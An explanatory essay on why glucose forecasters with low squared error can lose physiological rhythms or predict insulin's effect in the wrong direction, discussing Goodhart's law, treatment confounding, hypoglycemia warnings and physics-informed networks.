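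The clinical importance of the fast rhythm is also uncertain. *Dynamical Phenotyping* suggests that glucose oscillations may be a sign of poor outcomes, if not a cause, but says this still has to be shown with data. Losing the rhythm matters more directly to anyone who interprets the fitted parameters as physiology.

The abstract of the journal version, *Interpretable physiological forecasting in the ICU using constrained data assimilation* (2023), reports the gains in accuracy but not the flattened rhythm.

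### A nearly perfect distribution with too little variance

The paper states that the distribution of patient 593's constrained forecasts matched that of the readings "nearly perfectly", including the tails. This seems to conflict with a figure caption for the same patient, which states that the forecasts underestimated the variance of glucose.

Both descriptions could be roughly right, because a distribution collected over several weeks contains slow changes as well as fast ones. Suppose a patient's average level drifts with a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, and a two-hour rhythm adds a swing of 30 mg/dL above and below that level. The rhythm alone has a standard deviation of 21 mg/dL, and the drift and rhythm together have a standard deviation of 45 mg/dL. A forecast that follows the drift but omits the rhythm has a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, so on a plot its distribution would look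 much like the patient's.

A distribution also doesn't depend on the order of the values. A filter that jumps to a new level after every reading can therefore produce a realistic spread of forecasts even if every copy of the model is flat between readings. The researchers compared the distributions only by eye and reported no measure of how closely they matched.

### Whether the limits themselves removed the rhythm

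Squared error may not be the only cause of the flattening. In the ultradian model, the amount of interstitial insulin averages 2.37 times the amount in plasma over a complete cycle. This ratio depends only on the two volumes, the exchange rate and the clearance time $t_i$, none of which the filter adjusted.

Under the severe limits, interstitial insulin cannot exceed 275 mU, which keeps average plasma insulin at or below 116 mU. Plasma insulin also cannot fall below 75 mU. The largest two-hour sine wave that keeps both insulin states within their limits swings plasma insulin by about 28 mU above and below 103 mU. At the standard settings for insulin secretion, this corresponds to glucose swings of about 11 mg/dL in each direction. The filter would have to keep correcting a model with a stronger rhythm because it would repeatedly cross the limits, while a steady model could stay within them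 indefinitely. The limits could therefore favor flat models even if the filter minimized something other than squared error.

The stricter ultra-severe limits require at least 100 mU of insulin in plasma, which implies an average of at least 237 mU between the cells, but they allow only 175 mU between the cells. No lasting trajectory of the model can satisfy both limits, which may be why these limits worsened forecasts for patients whom the unconstrained filter had tracked well.

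These calculations assume that the limits are amounts in mU, as the appendix implies. A follow-up paper, *A new approach to data assimilation initialization problems with sparse data* (Albers, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2024), gives a sensible insulin range of 25 to 400 picomoles per liter, which is a concentration. If the 2023 limits were also concentrations in that unit, the severe range would allow a rhythm about twice as large, and the ultra-severe limits would no longer contradict each other. A run with the mild limits of 10–400 could help separate the two causes. Those limits reduced patient 593's MSE just as much, so if the rhythm was equally weak in that run, the narrow insulin range was probably not the cause.

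### The sampling conjecture

Albers and colleagues attribute the dynamics mismatch to sparse readings combined with squared error. Their argument starts from the linear Kalman filter, whose best solution is the conditional mean. A nonlinear model has many parameter sets that fit about equally well, some producing a rhythm and others a steady level. Frequent readings show which kind is right. As readings become rarer, the difference in squared error between the two shrinks, and a steady level at the average of the data becomes one of the good solutions.

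Based on this, they conjecture that above some sampling rate, a nonlinear model and filter can outperform every linear pair, and that as the rate drops below that threshold, the probability that a linear pair is the best solution for all Kalman-type filters approaches one. They suggest the Nyquist rate as an example of such a threshold. It is two readings per cycle of the fastest oscillation, or one an hour for a two-hour rhythm. The nine patients averaged about a third of that rate over their whole stays.

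Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the researchers say a proof would be difficult. It is also too loosely worded to prove. It does not specify what is random, so the probability has no definite meaning. It treats the linear solution as a steady level, but a linear model can oscillate, as a frictionless pendulum does for small swings. The Nyquist rate applies to evenly spaced readings, but hospital readings are unevenly spaced.

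The conjecture, even if some version of it is true, concerns which model forecasts best, presumably by squared error. A steady linear model could forecast best at eight readings a day and still describe the patient's physiology incorrectly. In that case, it would make sense to use a simpler model for the forecast but not to interpret it as a description of how the body regulates glucose.

### Limitations

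The researchers acknowledge that nine curated records are a small sample. They included only rapid- and short-acting insulin and left out other drugs that affect glucose, such as glucocorticoids (steroids that raise it). They also tested only one physiological model with one family of filters. A particle filter, or a model with a different mechanism for the rhythm, might have given different results.

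Errors in recorded times are another problem. In one experiment, Albers and colleagues added to the record the small amounts of glucose that patients received in the fluid used to deliver other drugs. With eight parameters, the unconstrained MSE rose for seven of the nine patients, even though the record was more complete. For patient 851, it roughly doubled, from 4,799 to 9,792. The recorded times of these infusions could be wrong by tens or hundreds of minutes.

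### Is this an instance of Goodhart's law?

Albers and colleagues attribute their result to sparse data and squared error, without appealing to Goodhart's law. Calling the result an instance of that law is therefore an interpretation.

There is a reasonable case for that interpretation, because the MSE improved while the model got worse at reproducing one part of the physiology that the MSE was supposed to represent. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a form of extremal Goodhart, called change in regime, in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at a boundary. The ultradian model has such a boundary between oscillating and steady behavior. While the model oscillates, reducing the error can improve the size and timing of its rhythm. Once the filter has moved to parameters that give a steady level, reducing the error further only improves the estimate of the average.

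El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term "Goodhart's law" more broadly and count overfitting as an instance. The study probably qualifies under that definition, but so would many ordinary failures of statistical models, and the label would add little to an explanation of what went wrong.

Manheim and Garrabrant's narrower definition requires that optimization cause the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. The study varied the limits, not the amount of optimization. Limits restrict what the optimizer can do, so optimization pressure was, if anything, lower in the runs that lost the rhythm. Given the same prediction and reading, a constrained update can never achieve a lower value of the filter's objective than an unconstrained one. The error on the next reading fell because the filter had less freedom to fit each reading by moving insulin to absurd levels. The researchers compare this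 to regularization, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

In patient 593's forecast, the limits replaced impossible values with plausible ones that oscillated too little. It is also hard to argue that this made the forecast less physiological overall, and most clinicians would presumably choose the constrained version.

One simpler explanation is that the loss was misspecified from the start. Squared error favors the conditional mean however strongly one optimizes it, so a flat forecast could be the correct answer under a loss that doesn't match the goal. *Embedded Agency* calls Goodhart's law the "misspecification-amplifying effect", which helps distinguish the law from misspecification itself. A gap between loss and goal can exist before anyone optimizes, and the law concerns what happens to that gap as optimization gets stronger. The study did not measure this.

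The other explanation is sparse data. If staff had measured glucose every five minutes, a flat forecast would have missed every swing, and a model with the right rhythm and timing would have had a much lower MSE than the flat forecast.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) distinguish these two sources of error in machine learning generally. Estimation error arises because developers have only a finite sample of the situations that matter. Misspecification would remain even with perfect data, because the formal objective differs from what the developers want. Maier and colleagues argue that either gap can lead to a Goodhart failure under strong optimization. Sparse data could therefore be the starting point for such a failure. For patient 593, however, sparse readings and squared error, perhaps together with the narrow insulin limits, are enough to explain the lost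 rhythm without assuming excessive optimization.

### How to test the Goodhart interpretation

A proper test would resemble a dose–response study of a drug, with optimization pressure as the dose. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test in simulated environments where a program chooses actions to earn a reward. They optimized an imperfect reward at increasing pressure and recorded the true reward at each level. They count a Goodhart effect only if the true reward first rises and then falls, and they measure its size as the drop from the peak to the true reward at full pressure.

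This happened in 19.3% of their experiments, so an imperfect proxy does not guarantee a decline. Comparing only two levels can also miss the turning point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, performance also rose and then fell. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the decline was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

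For the glucose model, the dose could be the number of starting points or iterations in a search for the parameters that best fit a patient's first day. The patients, readings, model and limits would stay the same. At each dose, researchers would record the MSE on both the fitted readings and later ones, along with a physiological measure that the search does not optimize, such as how closely the model's swings match those on a continuous glucose monitor. In simulated patients, whose insulin is known, the error in the insulin estimate would be another good measure.

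Goodhart's law predicts that the physiological measure will improve at low doses and then worsen while the MSE on the fitted readings keeps falling. If the rhythm is poor at every dose, misspecification is the better explanation. Repeating the experiment with readings every 5, 15, 60 and 120 minutes would show how much of the problem comes from sparse data.

The result would affect the choice of remedy. Karwowski and colleagues developed a rule for stopping optimization early that provably avoids the decline in their setting. A similar rule might preserve a glucose rhythm that is present partway through the search, but it could not restore one that the readings and the loss function never supported.

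The closest thing to such an experiment so far is one comparison in the 2024 follow-up. Albers and colleagues fitted patient 593's first 24 hours from a few thousand random starting points and then ran the constrained filter. The MSE fell further and the oscillations disappeared completely, which is the direction Goodhart's law predicts, but two levels of optimization are too few to show whether the physiology improved before it got worse.

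## Forecasters that predict the wrong response to treatment

A forecast can track a patient's glucose closely and still be wrong about what would happen if the insulin dose changed. More frequent readings do not prevent this. Namazi and Shakeri trained forecasters on simulated records from continuous glucose monitors, which supply up to 288 readings a day, and most of the forecasters predicted that extra basal insulin would raise glucose rather than lower it.

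### Treatment confounding

The error comes from how patients and pumps produce the records. A meal, an illness or stress pushes glucose up. The person or the pump responds with more insulin, which acts slowly, so glucose stays high for a while after the dose. When glucose is low or falling, the pump cuts insulin, and glucose stays low for a while. Larger doses therefore precede higher glucose in the records. This misleading association, called treatment confounding, lets a model lower its prediction error by treating insulin as a sign that glucose will be high.

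A small example shows how a forecaster can achieve a lower MSE by predicting the wrong direction of response to insulin. Suppose each extra unit of insulin lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL over the next hour, and a pump gives one extra unit for every 30 mg/dL that glucose would otherwise rise. The records contain equal numbers of three kinds of hour, and the forecaster's only input is the extra dose.

| Rise without extra insulin (mg/dL) | Extra units | Recorded change | Forecast at −10 per unit | Forecast at 0 per unit | Forecast at +20 per unit |
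|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | +20 | −10 | 0 | +20 |
| 60 | 2 | +40 | −20 | 0 | +40 |
| **MSE** | | | 1,500 | 667 | 0 |

The forecast that uses the true effect of insulin has the highest MSE, and the forecast that gives this effect the wrong sign has an MSE of 0. Adding the best constant to each forecast doesn't change the order, since the MSEs become 600, 267 and 0. More records of the same kind would not change the order either.

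Suppose someone whose glucose is steady at 85 mg/dL takes two extra units of insulin by mistake. The fitted model predicts a rise to 125 mg/dL, but glucose falls to 65 mg/dL.

The size of the error follows from a standard formula. Let $D$ be the rise that would occur without extra insulin, $u$ the extra dose and $e$ the true drop per unit. The straight line that minimizes squared error has slope

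$$b = -e + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u, D)}{\operatorname{Var}(u)}.$$

In the example, the second term is 30, so the slope is −10 + 30 = +20. If the pump gave enough insulin to cancel every rise exactly, the slope would be zero and insulin would appear to do nothing.

Recent glucose readings give a forecaster some information about $D$, which reduces the confounding. But the readings don't reflect a meal until its glucose reaches the blood, so a bolus the person has just taken to cover a meal still predicts a rise.

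Even when meals are recorded, a model may be unable to separate the effect of carbohydrate from that of insulin, which is another identifiability problem. Suppose 10 grams of carbohydrate raise a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the person always takes one unit of insulin with them, which lowers it by 30. The records show a net rise of 10. A model could attribute +40 to the carbohydrate and −30 to the insulin, but it would fit equally well if it attributed the whole +10 to the carbohydrate or the whole +10 to the insulin. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) points out that people on standard pump therapy calculate boluses from carbohydrate with a simple formula, so real datasets such as OhioT1DM have nearly this structure.

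*Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) expresses the problem in causal notation. A model fitted to records estimates glucose given that a patient *received* a dose, $p(G \mid \text{history}, U=u)$, and MSE on recorded data measures only the accuracy of that estimate. Someone planning treatment needs to estimate glucose given that they *impose* the dose, $p(G \mid \text{history}, \text{do}(U=u))$.

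### A simulator with paired insulin plans

Nobody can give the same patient two different doses at the same moment and compare the results. Namazi and Shakeri therefore used the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for testing insulin-delivery software before human trials. They simulated 100 adults for 15 days under Control-IQ, a commercial system that adjusts basal insulin and adds correction boluses automatically. They used 70 for training, 10 for tuning and 20 for testing.

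For each test adult, they picked four moments on the last day and reran the four hours after each one with different insulin. The person, history, meals and random seed stayed the same. The basal plans multiplied the background rate by factors from 0 to 4. The bolus plans added insulin at the start, up to three times the person's average bolus.

The simulated records were strongly confounded. Basal insulin correlated positively with later glucose in the records (+0.451), but negatively when the researchers changed the basal rate themselves (−0.931). For boluses, the two correlations were +0.458 and −0.904.

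They trained seven forecasters only on the ordinary records. Two of them, ARIMAX and DLinear, were linear. ARIMAX predicts the next reading from two earlier readings and four hours of insulin, then repeats the step. DLinear forecasts each input separately, so its glucose forecast cannot depend on insulin. The other five were the neural networks GRU, iTransformer, AttenGluco, PatchMLP, and a version of PatchMLP trained with the Glimmer loss, which was designed for glucose.

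Namazi and Shakeri scored the predicted responses in three ways. A plan's effect is the glucose under that plan minus the glucose under the original plan, and effect RMSE is the typical gap between the predicted and simulated effects. Sign agreement is the percentage of effects that a forecaster predicts in the right direction. Action regret compares plans by risk, which is the four-hour average of an index that is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at both 70 and 180. It is the simulated risk of the plan with the lowest predicted risk, minus the simulated risk of the best available plan.

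In the following table, effect RMSE and sign agreement are for glucose four hours after the change. The ordinary RMSE comes from separately trained versions of the models, which made 60-minute forecasts for participants in DCLP3, a clinical trial of people aged 14 to 71 who used Control-IQ.

| Forecaster | RMSE (mg/dL) | Basal effect RMSE | Basal sign agreement | Basal regret | Bolus effect RMSE | Bolus sign agreement | Bolus regret |
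|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 24.4 | 141 | 4.7% | 4.9 | 26 | 86% | 3.8 |
| DLinear | 23.1 | 52 | no response | 5.0 | 37 | no response | 3.9 |
| GRU | 22.3 | 87 | 9.5% | 4.7 | 30 | 76% | 3.1 |
| iTransformer | 23.4 | 98 | 6.1% | 4.6 | 38 | 48% | 3.7 |
| PatchMLP | 23.5 | 100 | 5.9% | 4.7 | 31 | 76% | 1.9 |
| AttenGluco | 22.0 | 98 | 5.5% | 4.5 | 39 | 62% | 2.0 |
| PatchMLP, Glimmer loss | 22.8 | 100 | 5.6% | 4.7 | 31 | 73% | 1.7 |

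Six of the seven forecasters predicted the wrong direction for more than 90% of basal changes and ranked the basal plans almost in reverse order. The RMSEs on ordinary simulated records don't reveal this problem, since they differ by less than 3 mg/dL. ARIMAX had an RMSE of about 27 mg/dL over four hours on these records, but its error in predicting the effect of a basal change was 141 mg/dL. Training PatchMLP with the Glimmer loss instead of its original loss barely changed its predicted responses to basal changes.

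### Reversed responses and null responses

DLinear fails differently, by predicting that insulin has no effect. Its effect RMSE is therefore the typical size of the real effect, which is 52 mg/dL for basal changes. Any forecaster with a higher effect RMSE predicts the effect less accurately than one that ignores insulin. All six forecasters with reversed basal responses were above this baseline. For boluses, the baseline is 37 mg/dL. iTransformer and AttenGluco were slightly above it, and the other four were below it.

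A forecaster that predicts no response to treatment is useless for dosing, but this error is easier to recognize than a reversed response. Every plan gets the same forecast, so software could detect that it has no basis for choosing between them. A reversed response produces a clear ranking of the plans, but in the wrong order.

The bolus results look better mainly because the table shows the response after four hours. Thirty minutes after the change, ARIMAX and the neural networks predicted the right direction for only 7 to 26% of bolus plans. One of the thirteen plans added no insulin, which should give about 8% agreement automatically, so three of the networks were wrong for nearly every plan that did add insulin. After two hours, every one of these models was still right for less than 50% of the plans.

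DLinear's baseline also shows that the insulin had little effect by 30 minutes. Basal changes had moved simulated glucose by less than 0.1 mg/dL, and added boluses had moved it by about 1 mg/dL. The other forecasters nevertheless predicted basal effects of roughly 15 to 53 mg/dL.

The way the forecasters received insulin data probably contributed to this. Each forecaster received the insulin plan for the next four hours. In the training records, Control-IQ had set those doses in response to changing glucose, so the plan contained information about the readings the forecaster had to predict. High insulin three hours ahead was good evidence that glucose would be high by then. The forecasters also received no meal data, so boluses were the clearest sign of a meal. A forecaster trained with only past insulin, or with meal data, might reverse the effect less strongly. Namazi and Shakeri say the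 correlations are consistent with confounding but do not establish it as the only cause.

### Choosing a dose from a reversed forecast

In 38 of the 80 test episodes, the plan with the lowest simulated risk was to quadruple basal insulin. The six forecasters with reversed responses each selected a complete stop in 20 to 36 of those episodes. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Stopping basal insulin was the best plan in six episodes, and iTransformer selected an increase in five of them, including one fourfold increase. For basal insulin, following any trained forecaster led to higher regret than keeping Control-IQ's original plan, which scored 3.0.

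Good sign agreement for boluses did not guarantee good choices either. ARIMAX had the highest sign agreement, at 86%, but its forecasts led to no added insulin in 67 of the 80 episodes, and its regret was nearly the highest. A likely reason is that it falsely predicted a large early rise in glucose, which affects the risk index over all four hours but not the sign agreement in the table, which is measured only at the end. AttenGluco had a sign agreement of only 62%, but its early errors were much smaller and its regret was about half that of ARIMAX.

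The regret scores favor large doses, partly because the simulation stops after four hours and ignores any later low blood sugar caused by insulin that is still active. Always choosing the same plan, picked with hindsight, gave a regret of 0.8 for basal insulin and 1.2 for boluses, lower than any forecaster achieved. That plan's match rate of 47.5% in both cases suggests that it was the largest dose available. Namazi and Shakeri warn against reading these results as dosing advice. They repeated the comparison with the multipliers capped at two, and the forecasters still chose poorly, but the cap doesn't remove the advantage of large doses within a four-hour window.

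### How far the simulated evidence reaches

The simulator is also a model, and its equations define the true response in this test, so an effect RMSE measures agreement with those equations. Relying on the simulator matters little for the direction of the effect, because extra insulin lowers glucose in real people too. It matters more for the size and timing of the response, and therefore for regret. The test also covered only virtual adults under one controller, and included some doses that no clinician would order. As Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues note, real glucose also depends on activity, stress, illness and variable absorption, much of which goes unrecorded. The figure of more than 90% therefore applies to these forecasters in this set-up and is not an estimate of how often forecasters in use are wrong.

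Other studies found the same reversal under different conditions. Lee and colleagues used an open-source version of the simulator, with ten virtual adults who took boluses according to the standard formula. They compared a neural network that received both insulin and carbohydrate data with the forecaster in Loop, an open-source insulin-delivery system that models the effects of insulin and carbohydrates separately. On ordinary records, the network was much more accurate, with a 30-minute RMSE of 11.6 mg/dL compared with 18.5 mg/dL for Loop. But when its input included insulin without a meal, the network tended to predict a rise in glucose.

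Lee and colleagues then let each forecaster choose mealtime boluses by comparing 50 random doses. Glucose was in the target range 77% of the time with the network and 86% with Loop, and below range 4.3% of the time with the network and 2.6% with Loop. The network's four-hour RMSE was 23 mg/dL for combinations of meal and dose like those in its training data and 63 mg/dL for unfamiliar ones, while Loop's was about 50 mg/dL for both. An RMSE calculated on recorded doses covers only the familiar combinations. Lee and colleagues expect suitably trained networks to overtake rule-based forecasters, and do not conclude that the rule-based approach is better in general.

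In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) trained two nearly identical networks on six weeks of data from a real person, the OhioT1DM participant who had recorded her meals and insulin most carefully. One network received raw insulin and carbohydrate entries. The other received them after a fixed filter had spread each entry over the hours in which it acts. The network given raw entries had a slightly lower 30-minute RMSE, 21.43 mg/dL against 21.67.

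The researchers then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and found that insulin tended to raise the raw version's forecasts and lower the filtered version's. They connected each network to a simple program that suggests a correction bolus when glucose is above 180 two hours after a meal. The program tries several doses and picks the one with the best predicted glucose, with a small penalty for more insulin. With the raw version, it never suggested a bolus, which makes sense if insulin appears to raise glucose further. With the filtered version, its suggestions raised the median time in range from 61% to 81%. The reversed insulin effect came from a real patient's data, but only five meals qualified for the dosing test, and the researchers had to simulate the glucose that would have followed the new doses.

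The problem extends beyond mealtime insulin. In *Hybrid2 Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, Zou, Levine and colleagues found that neural networks predicted glucose after exercise better than a mechanistic model did, but ranked the effects of treatments less accurately. Some hybrids of the two kinds of model also ranked the effects incorrectly.

### Warnings of low glucose

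A forecaster used only to raise alarms doesn't have to compare doses, so Namazi and Shakeri tested warnings separately, on records from four clinical trials. They counted three readings in a row below 70 mg/dL, taken five minutes apart, as an episode of low glucose. A forecaster raised an alarm if any value it predicted for the next hour fell below a cutoff, and then raised no more for at least an hour. The researchers set each cutoff on separate patients, aiming for two false alarms per patient-day.

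Warning recall here is the percentage of episodes for which the alarm came at least 15 minutes ahead. The researchers compared episodes that began within 30 minutes after a bolus with all other episodes. The recall values below are averages over eight trained forecasters: the seven types above and a simple linear one based on glucose, its trend and an estimate of active insulin.

| Trial | Ages | Insulin system | People (test group) | Test episodes after a bolus | Recall after a bolus | Recall, other episodes |
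|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 14–71 | Control-IQ | 114 (24) | 32 | 72% | 88% |
| DCLP5 | 6–13 | Control-IQ | 100 (20) | 305 | 30% | 57% |
| PEDAP | 2–5 | Control-IQ | 99 (21) | 424 | 23% | 45% |
| IOBP2 | 6–79 | iLet | 330 (67) | 113 | 73% | 81% |

Across all four trials, average recall was 49.5% after a bolus and 67.6% for other episodes. Recall was lower after a bolus in all 32 combinations of forecaster and trial, and the difference was statistically clear in 19 of them. The evidence is strongest for the two trials in children. DCLP3 had few episodes after a bolus, and in IOBP2 the iLet gave small automatic boluses so often that a recent bolus is less informative.

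Reversed insulin responses cannot fully explain this gap, because DLinear and a forecast that repeats the last reading showed the same gap, and neither uses insulin data. Large added boluses moved glucose by only about 1 mg/dL in 30 minutes in the simulator, so the latest bolus also had little time to act. Earlier insulin that was still active seems a more likely cause of many of these lows. Whatever the cause, these episodes were harder to predict, and an overall average does not show this.

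### Why average error hides the difficult hours

The 20 test patients in DCLP5 had 1,967 low-glucose episodes in 2,041 days of observation, or about one a day. A forecaster makes 288 forecasts a day, and only 12 fall in the hour before an episode. The hours before the 305 episodes that followed a bolus contain about 0.6% of all forecasts.

Suppose one forecaster has an RMSE of 30 mg/dL everywhere, and a second is identical except that its errors are twice as large in the hour before each of those 305 episodes. The second forecaster's overall RMSE is only slightly higher, at 30.3 mg/dL. A developer could easily offset that increase by reducing its errors on uneventful nights by a few percent. It would then have a lower overall RMSE than the first forecaster, even though its warnings before the episodes would still be worse.

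Errors are also much smaller in quiet periods. GRU's 60-minute RMSE in DCLP5 was 20 mg/dL overnight, 39 mg/dL for forecasts made soon after a bolus, and 31 mg/dL overall.

Forecasters with lower RMSE are sometimes better at warning. In the two trials in children, GRU and AttenGluco had the lowest RMSEs and were among the better forecasters at warning. In IOBP2, however, GRU had the lowest RMSE, at 24.1 mg/dL, but gave timely warning of only 79% of episodes, while DLinear had an RMSE of 26.4 mg/dL and warned of 86% at the same rate of false alarms. Which of the two warns better depends on how much time users need to respond. If they need 25 minutes instead of 15, GRU warns of slightly more episodes than DLinear, 53% against 50%.

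### Can a warning system ignore the problem?

A confounded forecaster is defensible if it is used only for passive warning. A warning requires predicting what will happen under the patient's usual treatment, and the misleading association helps with that. If someone takes a bolus and forgets to record the meal, the bolus is evidence that they ate. A forecaster that considered only insulin's true effect would predict a fall in glucose and might raise a false alarm. Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues also argue that the right validation measure depends on the intended use, and that therapy planning may require additional checks of how a model responds to hypothetical treatments. In the comparison by Prendin and colleagues, the network with the correct sign for insulin's effect was slightly less accurate on recorded data, which is consistent with the association being useful for passive warning.

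It no longer applies once anyone uses the forecast to compare treatments. This can happen without a formal change of purpose, for instance if an app redraws the predicted curve when the user enters a planned bolus. A direction test would catch a reversed response because it checks which way the curve moves when only the dose changes.

The defense also weakens when the treatment policy changes. If new pump software gives insulin earlier, or in smaller and more frequent doses, the old association between insulin and later glucose no longer holds. A successful alarm has a similar effect. If people eat when it sounds, many predicted lows never happen, and a model retrained on those records may learn that the warning signs are harmless.

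Even with a stable treatment policy, a passive alarm can fail when a patient receives an unusual dose. The person at 85 mg/dL who took two units by mistake needed a warning, but the confounded model predicted 125 mg/dL, so the alarm would not have gone off. Dosing mistakes like this are rare in the records, so the model's errors on them barely affect the MSE.

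## Building physiological equations into trained forecasters

A direction test can check a forecaster only after training, but developers can also try to prevent reversed responses by building known physiology into it. One way is to add a penalty to the training loss when a network's predictions differ from those of a physiological model. Another is to keep the model's equations as a core and let a network learn corrections to them. A third is to choose an architecture that makes certain responses impossible.

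These designs differ in what they guarantee, and only some of them impose hard constraints.

| Design | Constraint | What holds for every input | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for disagreeing with a physiological model | Soft | Nothing | Any response, if accuracy outweighs the penalty |
| Mechanistic core with unrestricted corrections | Soft in effect | Nothing | The corrections can cancel or reverse the core's response |
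| Separate compartments | Hard | A quantity never depends on an input that has no path to it | The direction and size of the permitted effects |
| Monotone network | Hard | The response to a chosen input never has the wrong sign | The size and timing of the response, which may be zero |
| Projection or non-negative layer | Hard | Predicted values stay in range | Rhythm and response to treatment |

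### A penalty for disagreeing with an equation

*PMB-NN* (Zhang, Que and Wang, 2026) tested the penalty design on records from 25 people with type 1 diabetes, whose median age was 65. All of them used automated insulin delivery, so treatment confounding was likely. Each person had six to eight weeks of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data, but the earlier weeks lacked basal doses, so the researchers trained separate models for the periods with and without them. They used the first 70% of each period for training, the next 10% for choosing the best version of each model, and the last 20% for testing.

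Their forecaster, PMB-NN, has two parts. The first is a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies learned filters to the last three hours of data. The second is an equation with four personal parameters:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -k_G\,(G-G_b) - S_I\,\text{IOB} + k_{\text{carb}}\,\text{COB}.$$

Glucose returns to an operating point $G_b$ at a rate $k_G$. Insulin on board (IOB), the insulin still active from earlier doses, lowers glucose with strength $S_I$, and carbohydrate on board (COB) raises it with strength $k_{\text{carb}}$. IOB and COB decay with fixed time constants of 240 and 120 minutes, respectively. The equation resembles the minimal stochastic glucose model without its random term.

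Fixed bounds keep $S_I$ and $k_{\text{carb}}$ from going below zero, so the equation on its own can never reverse an effect. But the final forecast comes from the TCN alone, and the equation affects it only through the training loss. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions:

$$L_{\text{two}} = L_f + L_c, \qquad L_{\text{three}} = L_f + 0.5\,L_c + L_p.$$

All three terms are mean-squared errors. $L_f$ compares the network's forecast with measured glucose, $L_c$ compares the network's forecast with the equation's forecast, and $L_p$ compares the equation's forecast with measured glucose.

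The effect of $L_c$ is easiest to see if the equation's forecast, $p$, is fixed. Let $m$ be the conditional mean and $\lambda$ the weight on $L_c$. The expected loss is then lowest when the network's forecast is

$$f = \frac{m+\lambda p}{1+\lambda},$$

a weighted average of what the records suggest and what the equation predicts. In the earlier example of a confounded pump, each extra unit of insulin truly lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL, but the records suggest that it raises glucose by 20. If the equation has the true effect, the compromise is as follows.

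| Weight $\lambda$ | Predicted change per unit (mg/dL) | MSE on the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +10 | 167 |
| 1 | +5 | 375 |
| 2 | 0 | 667 |
| 5 | −5 | 1,042 |

With equal weights, the forecast still moves in the wrong direction. A developer who tunes the penalty's weight to minimize error on the records will set it to zero.

PMB-NN also trains the equation's four parameters, but only through the $L_c$ term of its two-term loss, so they move toward whatever the network predicts. In the example, $S_I$ would fall to its lower bound of zero, and the network would settle at +10 instead of +5.

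### Accuracy and direction of response

The following table gives median absolute errors in mg/dL for the two-term version, four networks trained without the equation, and the equation fitted on its own. The last column gives the percentage of forecasts that fell or stayed the same when the researchers added a two-unit correction bolus when glucose was 180 mg/dL or more.

| Forecaster | With basal records: 30, 60, 120 min | Without basal records: 30, 60, 120 min | Expected direction, added bolus |
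|---|---|---|---|
| PMB-NN, two-term | 16.24, 25.00, 30.20 | 15.38, 24.21, 31.79 | 85% |
| TCN | 16.23, 23.66, 30.46 | 16.65, 24.46, 31.26 | 71% |
| GRU | 15.81, 23.00, 30.32 | 17.32, 24.77, 32.93 | 11% |
| LSTM | 17.52, 24.41, 31.18 | 18.90, 25.23, 30.73 | 1% |
| Transformer | 16.03, 24.27, 30.12 | 18.65, 26.10, 31.54 | 41% |
| Equation alone | 18.89, 28.01, 33.53 | 16.60, 25.72, 33.23 | 100% |

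Without basal records, PMB-NN had significantly lower errors than every other forecaster at 30 and 60 minutes. With them, its errors did not differ significantly from those of any of the networks. It was more accurate than the equation alone in all six settings.

The GRU had the lowest error at 30 and 60 minutes with basal records, yet it responded to an added bolus in the expected direction only 11% of the time. The TCN, which is PMB-NN's network without the penalty, did so 71% of the time. Adding the penalty raised that share by 14 percentage points, much less than the differences among the networks without it. Zhang and colleagues trained each network from only one random starting point, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

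They also added 20 grams of carbohydrate when glucose was 80 mg/dL or lower. PMB-NN responded in the expected direction in 100% of cases, but the other networks did so in nearly every case, so this result is not evidence that the penalty helped.

PMB-NN did worse on two further tests. When the researchers raised IOB directly, without entering a new bolus, only 57% of its forecasts moved in the expected direction. The figure for COB was 56%, and both rates are barely above the 50% expected by chance. Two extra units of IOB lowered the median 60-minute forecast by 0.36 mg/dL, whereas the equation with PMB-NN's own median coefficients predicts a drop of 6 to 7 mg/dL. An added two-unit bolus lowered the forecast by 3.90 mg/dL.

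The response may be weak partly because $L_c$ compares the network with the equation only on recorded inputs. In those records, high IOB usually comes with high or rising glucose, so the network's output can roughly match the equation without the network learning the effect of IOB by itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IOB and COB may add little information beyond recent glucose.

They then plotted each model's 30-minute error against its average rate of expected responses over the four tests. PMB-NN was better than the TCN, GRU and LSTM on both measures. The transformer had a slightly higher average rate than PMB-NN but a larger error. It was also wrong for most added boluses, so to reach that average it must have responded correctly to about 78% or more of the changes in IOB and COB. PMB-NN would therefore be the better choice for someone who wants to know what happens after a bolus,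 despite its lower average.

### Why the third term did not help

Adding $L_p$ made no significant difference to overall error in any of the six settings. It did reduce errors at glucose levels above 180 mg/dL at all three horizons when basal records were available. But responses in the expected direction became significantly less common for COB at 120 minutes with basal records, and for correction boluses at 30 and 60 minutes without them.

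This result is unsurprising given the structure of the loss. The network supplies the forecast, but $L_p$ can change only the equation's four coefficients, so any benefit from $L_p$ has to reach the network through $L_c$, whose weight Zhang and colleagues had halved. In the pump example, halving that weight doubles the predicted effect in the wrong direction, from +5 to +10. Fitting the equation directly to the measurements also exposes its coefficients to the same confounded records. Zhang and colleagues prefer the two-term version, but they changed both terms at once, so their experiment cannot separate these effects.

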